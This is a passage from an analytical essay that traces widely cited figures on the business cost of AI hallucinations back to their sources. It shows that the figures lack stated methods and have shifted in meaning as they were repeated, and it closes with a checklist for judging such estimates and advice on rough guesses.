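The next step is to sort the results by date. Many marketing pages are undated, but the events they mention show how recent they must be. Four Dots' *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year* includes test results from February 2026, and an undated article by the consultancy ViviScape mentions trading losses in the first quarter of 2026. These clues date only the latest revision, since a company can add new facts to an old page.

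The reader traces the figure back from each article to the source it names, until somebody describes how they produced the number. That description should include a sample (whom or what they counted), a method (how they converted the counts to dollars) and a definition (what they treated as a hallucination and as a cost). Without these, nobody can check the number, even if many websites repeat it.

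### The $67.4 billion

The earliest dated appearance found is a post of 24 May 2025 by Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur. Spivack (2025), in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, credits the figure to AllAboutAI, a website that compiles statistics about AI, and describes no sample or method. His first paragraph describes the $67.4 billion as losses "attributed to" hallucinations. His conclusion calls them "documented losses", although he documents none in between. He also mentions a 22% fall in productivity from manual checking there, without naming a source.

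AllAboutAI is the earliest source found for the figure. Searches return articles that cite AllAboutAI but not its own page, and neither Spivack nor Four Dots explains how AllAboutAI got the number. AllAboutAI may have published a method, but Four Dots lists its report as a "primary compilation source", so the number may have come from an earlier source.

A total of this size is not absurd. At $60 an hour, $67.4 billion pays for 1.1 billion hours, or one hour a week for about 22 million people. The worked national example in the previous section came to $66 billion, but its inputs were invented, so it doesn't support the figure. The precision is harder to believe, because writing $67.4 billion instead of $70 billion implies that somebody knows the world's losses to within about 0.1%.

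Later writers credited the figure to different sources. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* attributes it to "Nova Spivack's research". UD's *What Is AI Hallucination?* (2026), a guide for business owners in Hong Kong, attributes it to a 2025 analysis by Suprmind, a product that Four Dots sells. Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, credits Four Dots itself. Every credit that can be traced leads back to AllAboutAI, though someone who read all of these could easily conclude that several teams had reached the figure independently.

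The meaning of the number also changed. Four Dots turned a loss for 2024 into a loss "a year" in the title of its article. It also said that losses are accelerating, which can't be inferred from a figure for one year. UD says the total includes legal disputes, customer complaints, damage to reputation and the time employees spend verifying output. ViviScape divides it into operational losses, clean-up and damage to reputation, and treats verification time as a separate cost. Spivack and Four Dots give no breakdown, so it is unclear where UD and ViviScape got their lists.

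ViviScape also puts the reputational share at $27.7 billion, or 41% of the total, and projects that losses will grow 66% to $112 billion in 2025, but it names no source for either figure. It cites "market data" for its claim that hallucinations contributed to $2.3 billion of trading losses in one quarter, but market data don't show why traders made the losing trades.

In *The $6.7 Billion Blind Spot*, Frisby writes that AI failures will cost enterprises upward of $6.7 billion annually, about a tenth of the original $67.4 billion figure, and credits "recent industry analysis". The web address of his article has 67 billion, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. His total is much smaller than the original even though it is supposed to cover more, including fines and legal settlements from AI failures in general. A report that gave the range of estimates as $6.7 billion to $67.4 billion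 would probably be using a typing error as its lower bound.

Roaming Pigs' article includes a sample program for catching invented statistics in AI output. The program compares each number with a list of verified ones, which includes 67.4, and Spivack is first among its trusted sources. This check can stop a statistic that a model has just made up, but it will pass one that people have repeated often enough for somebody to add it to the list.

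Another statistic from the same post changed even more. Spivack wrote that 47% of enterprise AI users had based at least one major decision on "potentially inaccurate" AI content, and credited a Deloitte survey. In Four Dots' version, 47% of executives had relied on content they never verified. In the subtitle of Roaming Pigs' article, 47% of enterprises had made major decisions on fabricated content. These claims describe different kinds of content (possibly inaccurate, unverified and fabricated) and count different groups (users, executives and companies).

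Several of these writers also have something to sell. Four Dots built Suprmind so that five AI models can check one another's answers, ViviScape designs AI systems with verification built in, and Frisby runs a consultancy on AI compliance. This doesn't show that the figure is false, but they had little reason to look for a method behind it.

### The 4.3 hours and the $14,200

Spivack's post contains the $14,200 but not the 4.3 hours. He describes the $14,200 as the yearly cost per enterprise employee of "hallucination mitigation efforts" and credits the research firm Forrester. Four Dots also credits Forrester, but for a report with a different title. UD attributes the figure to research that the National Law Review cited. The report title Spivack gives begins with "The Total Economic Impact", a phrase that Forrester uses for studies that vendors commission about their own products. If the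 report exists and is one of those studies, a reader would need to know which vendor paid for it.

The 4.3-hour figure is harder to trace. Four Dots attributes it to "Forbes/AllAboutAI" in a table and to Forrester in the same article's list of sources, and adds that its own staff spend roughly as long. Roaming Pigs uses the figure in its title but names no source.

One survey result is close to the 4.3-hour figure. TechRadar reports that executives surveyed by Foxit, a maker of PDF software, spent 4 hours 20 minutes (4.33 hours) a week validating AI output. Other workers spent 3 hours 50 minutes, so the average over both groups would be below 4.3 hours unless nearly everyone surveyed was an executive. Nothing connects the survey to the claim, and a near match is not surprising because answers to this sort of question tend to be a few hours a week. The origin of the 4.3-hour figure remains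 unknown.

The two figures do fit together arithmetically:

*$14,200 ÷ (4.3 hours × 52 weeks) = about $63.50 an hour*

That is $132,000 a year, which is reasonable as pay plus benefits for a well-paid office worker but high for the average employee. The calculation also assumes that people check AI output during their holidays. If they work 46 weeks a year, the implied cost is $72 an hour.

The $14,200 may be the hours multiplied by a wage, in which case it adds no evidence of its own. Or it may come from elsewhere and include software and training, as the word "mitigation" suggests, in which case ViviScape is wrong to present it as the cost of 4.3 hours.

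The total also depends on which employees are counted. Four Dots multiplies the $14,200 by 30 people who use AI tools and gets $426,000. For a firm of 500 people, ViviScape multiplies it by the 200 active AI users and gets $2.84 million. Spivack and UD write that the figure applies to *each* enterprise employee, which would make the total $7.1 million for the same 500-person firm.

The companion claims are also hard to reconcile with each other. If the $67.4 billion includes verification time, as UD states, and verification costs $14,200 per employee, then the cost for 4.7 million employees, about 3% of the American workforce, would equal the entire worldwide total. That would leave nothing for the lawsuits and bad decisions.

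Traceable surveys give lower numbers, though they measure slightly different things. Alongside the $67.4 billion, Parekh quotes a survey finding that employees lost 37% of the time AI saved them to correcting poor output. This finding can be traced in one step. CFO's *What's the ROI of AI?* reports that Workday, a business software company, surveyed 3,200 people and defined rework as "correcting, clarifying or rewriting low-quality AI-generated content". Most of them said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, and 37% of seven hours is 2.6 hours. In the *Work AI Index*, users reported spending 2.2 hours a week supervising AI output.

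These surveys have the same weaknesses as the workslop survey, but readers can at least see who answered Workday's survey and what the question covered, and can dispute its figure on that basis.

### Old results in the present tense

A figure produced by a sound method can still mislead because it is old. Spivack wrote in May 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.0 was the most reliable language model available and gave false information in 0.7% of responses. The number comes from a test by the company Vectara that checks whether a model's summary sticks to the source document. Roaming Pigs later used the 0.7% to show that "even the best current models hallucinate".

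Vectara has since replaced the test. According to a table from Four Dots, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of 0.7% on the old version and 3.3% on the new one, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4% on the new one. On the same version, the later model's rate is about three times higher, not the 15 times that comparing 0.7% with 10.4% would suggest. The increase is real, but it applies to summaries, and Four Dots notes that letting models reason before they answer makes them worse at this task and better at some others.

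Four Dots makes a similar mistake with legal questions. It reports that language models hallucinate on 69% to 88% of specific legal queries, but its source list gives no date for the study, which is by Stanford University researchers. The study appeared in January 2024, and the two percentages are for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were already old when Four Dots published the figures alongside results from 2026.

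METR's finding of a 19% slowdown can be misused in the same way. METR tested tools from early 2025, so a late-2026 article that says AI *makes* programmers 19% slower applies the result to tools METR didn't test.

It is safest to quote results in the past tense and name the model, the kind of task and the year the work was done. That year can be well before the year of publication, and a writer who cites a news story about a study may date the work another year too late without noticing.

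### What a defensible estimate states

A reader who has found the original source can check whether it states the following:

1. which quantity it estimates (gross, excess or avoidable cost) and whose losses it includes
2. what it compares the errors with, such as the same work done without AI
3. which people, tasks and model versions it covers, and in which months
4. which inputs somebody measured, and which are recollections or guesses
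5. what counted as an error, and who decided
6. how it treats rare large losses, and how much of the total comes from the largest few
7. how it avoids counting a loss twice, including refunds and fines
8. an interval, and which sources of uncertainty the interval leaves out
9. who paid for the work, and what they sell
10. where to find the data, or at least the questions and the calculation

The table below applies the list to four figures from earlier sections and to the $67.4 billion figure as websites repeat it. A "yes" scores two points and a "partly" scores one.

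| Does it state | $67.4 billion | BetterUp, $186 a month | EY, $4.4 million | NIST, $59.5 billion | CISQ, $2.41 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The comparison | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Population and date | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured inputs | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| What counts as an error | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
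| Rare large losses | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Overlap | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| An interval | No | No | No | No | No |
| Funding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The data | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Points out of 20 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 13 | 10 |

Some of these scores are debatable. BetterUp gets full marks for overlap only because it counts a single cost, the time of people who receive bad work. It gets half marks for its inputs because the $186 is based on workers' own estimates of their time and the salaries they reported, as Financial Planning's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise* explains. EY loses a point on errors because most of the risks in its survey are not AI mistakes.

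The points measure how much an estimate discloses, so an estimate can score well and still be wrong. CISQ earns points for explaining its calculation, but the explanation shows that three-quarters of its total is based on a list of news stories from 2017. That is the best reason not to use the total. NIST scores highest, but its data on software developers come from very few people.

The items also differ in importance. BetterUp nearly matches NIST on points, but a comparison with work done without AI could remove most of the cost it estimates. An estimate without such a comparison may still describe a gross cost, but an estimate without any measured input is a guess. Vendor funding is a reason to check the other items more carefully, but is not enough by itself to reject a figure.

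No column has an interval. Adding one would have been cheap for BetterUp and EY, which hold the individual answers.

### When a rough guess is enough

An order-of-magnitude guess is meant to be right only to within a factor of ten or so. It is good enough when every value in its range leads to the same decision.

Suppose a firm has 200 people who use an assistant and is deciding whether to spend $20,000 measuring how long they take to check its output. The time is unknown, but believable limits are half an hour and four hours a week per person. At $60 an hour for 46 weeks, checking costs between $276,000 and $2.2 million a year. Even at the low end, cutting checking by a tenth would save about $28,000 a year, so the study is probably worth buying if the firm thinks it could achieve such a cut.

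When an estimate multiplies several uncertain factors, some of the errors in those factors cancel out. If each of three factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in the worst case. But if the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of only about 7 at the same level of confidence. The errors don't cancel when one person's optimism skews every factor in the same direction.

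This method doesn't work for an excess cost, which is the difference between two amounts of similar size. In the earlier section's imaginary firm, errors cost $11 million a year with AI and $7 million without it. If the firm knew each amount only to within a factor of two, the excess could be from about minus $8 million to plus $19 million, and the firm wouldn't know whether AI had raised or lowered the cost of its errors.

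The wording should make clear that nobody measured the result, and one significant figure is enough. The firm with 200 users could write: "Checking AI output probably costs us between $0.3 million and $2 million a year. This is a guess based on the number of users and a range of half an hour to four hours of checking per user each week. We have not timed anyone or subtracted the checking we would do without AI."

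A writer who has to mention the $67.4 billion figure can attribute it to AllAboutAI and say that it is widely repeated, but that the articles repeating it give no method. When a number is a guess, its range belongs in the same phrase, because people copy numbers without the sentences around them.
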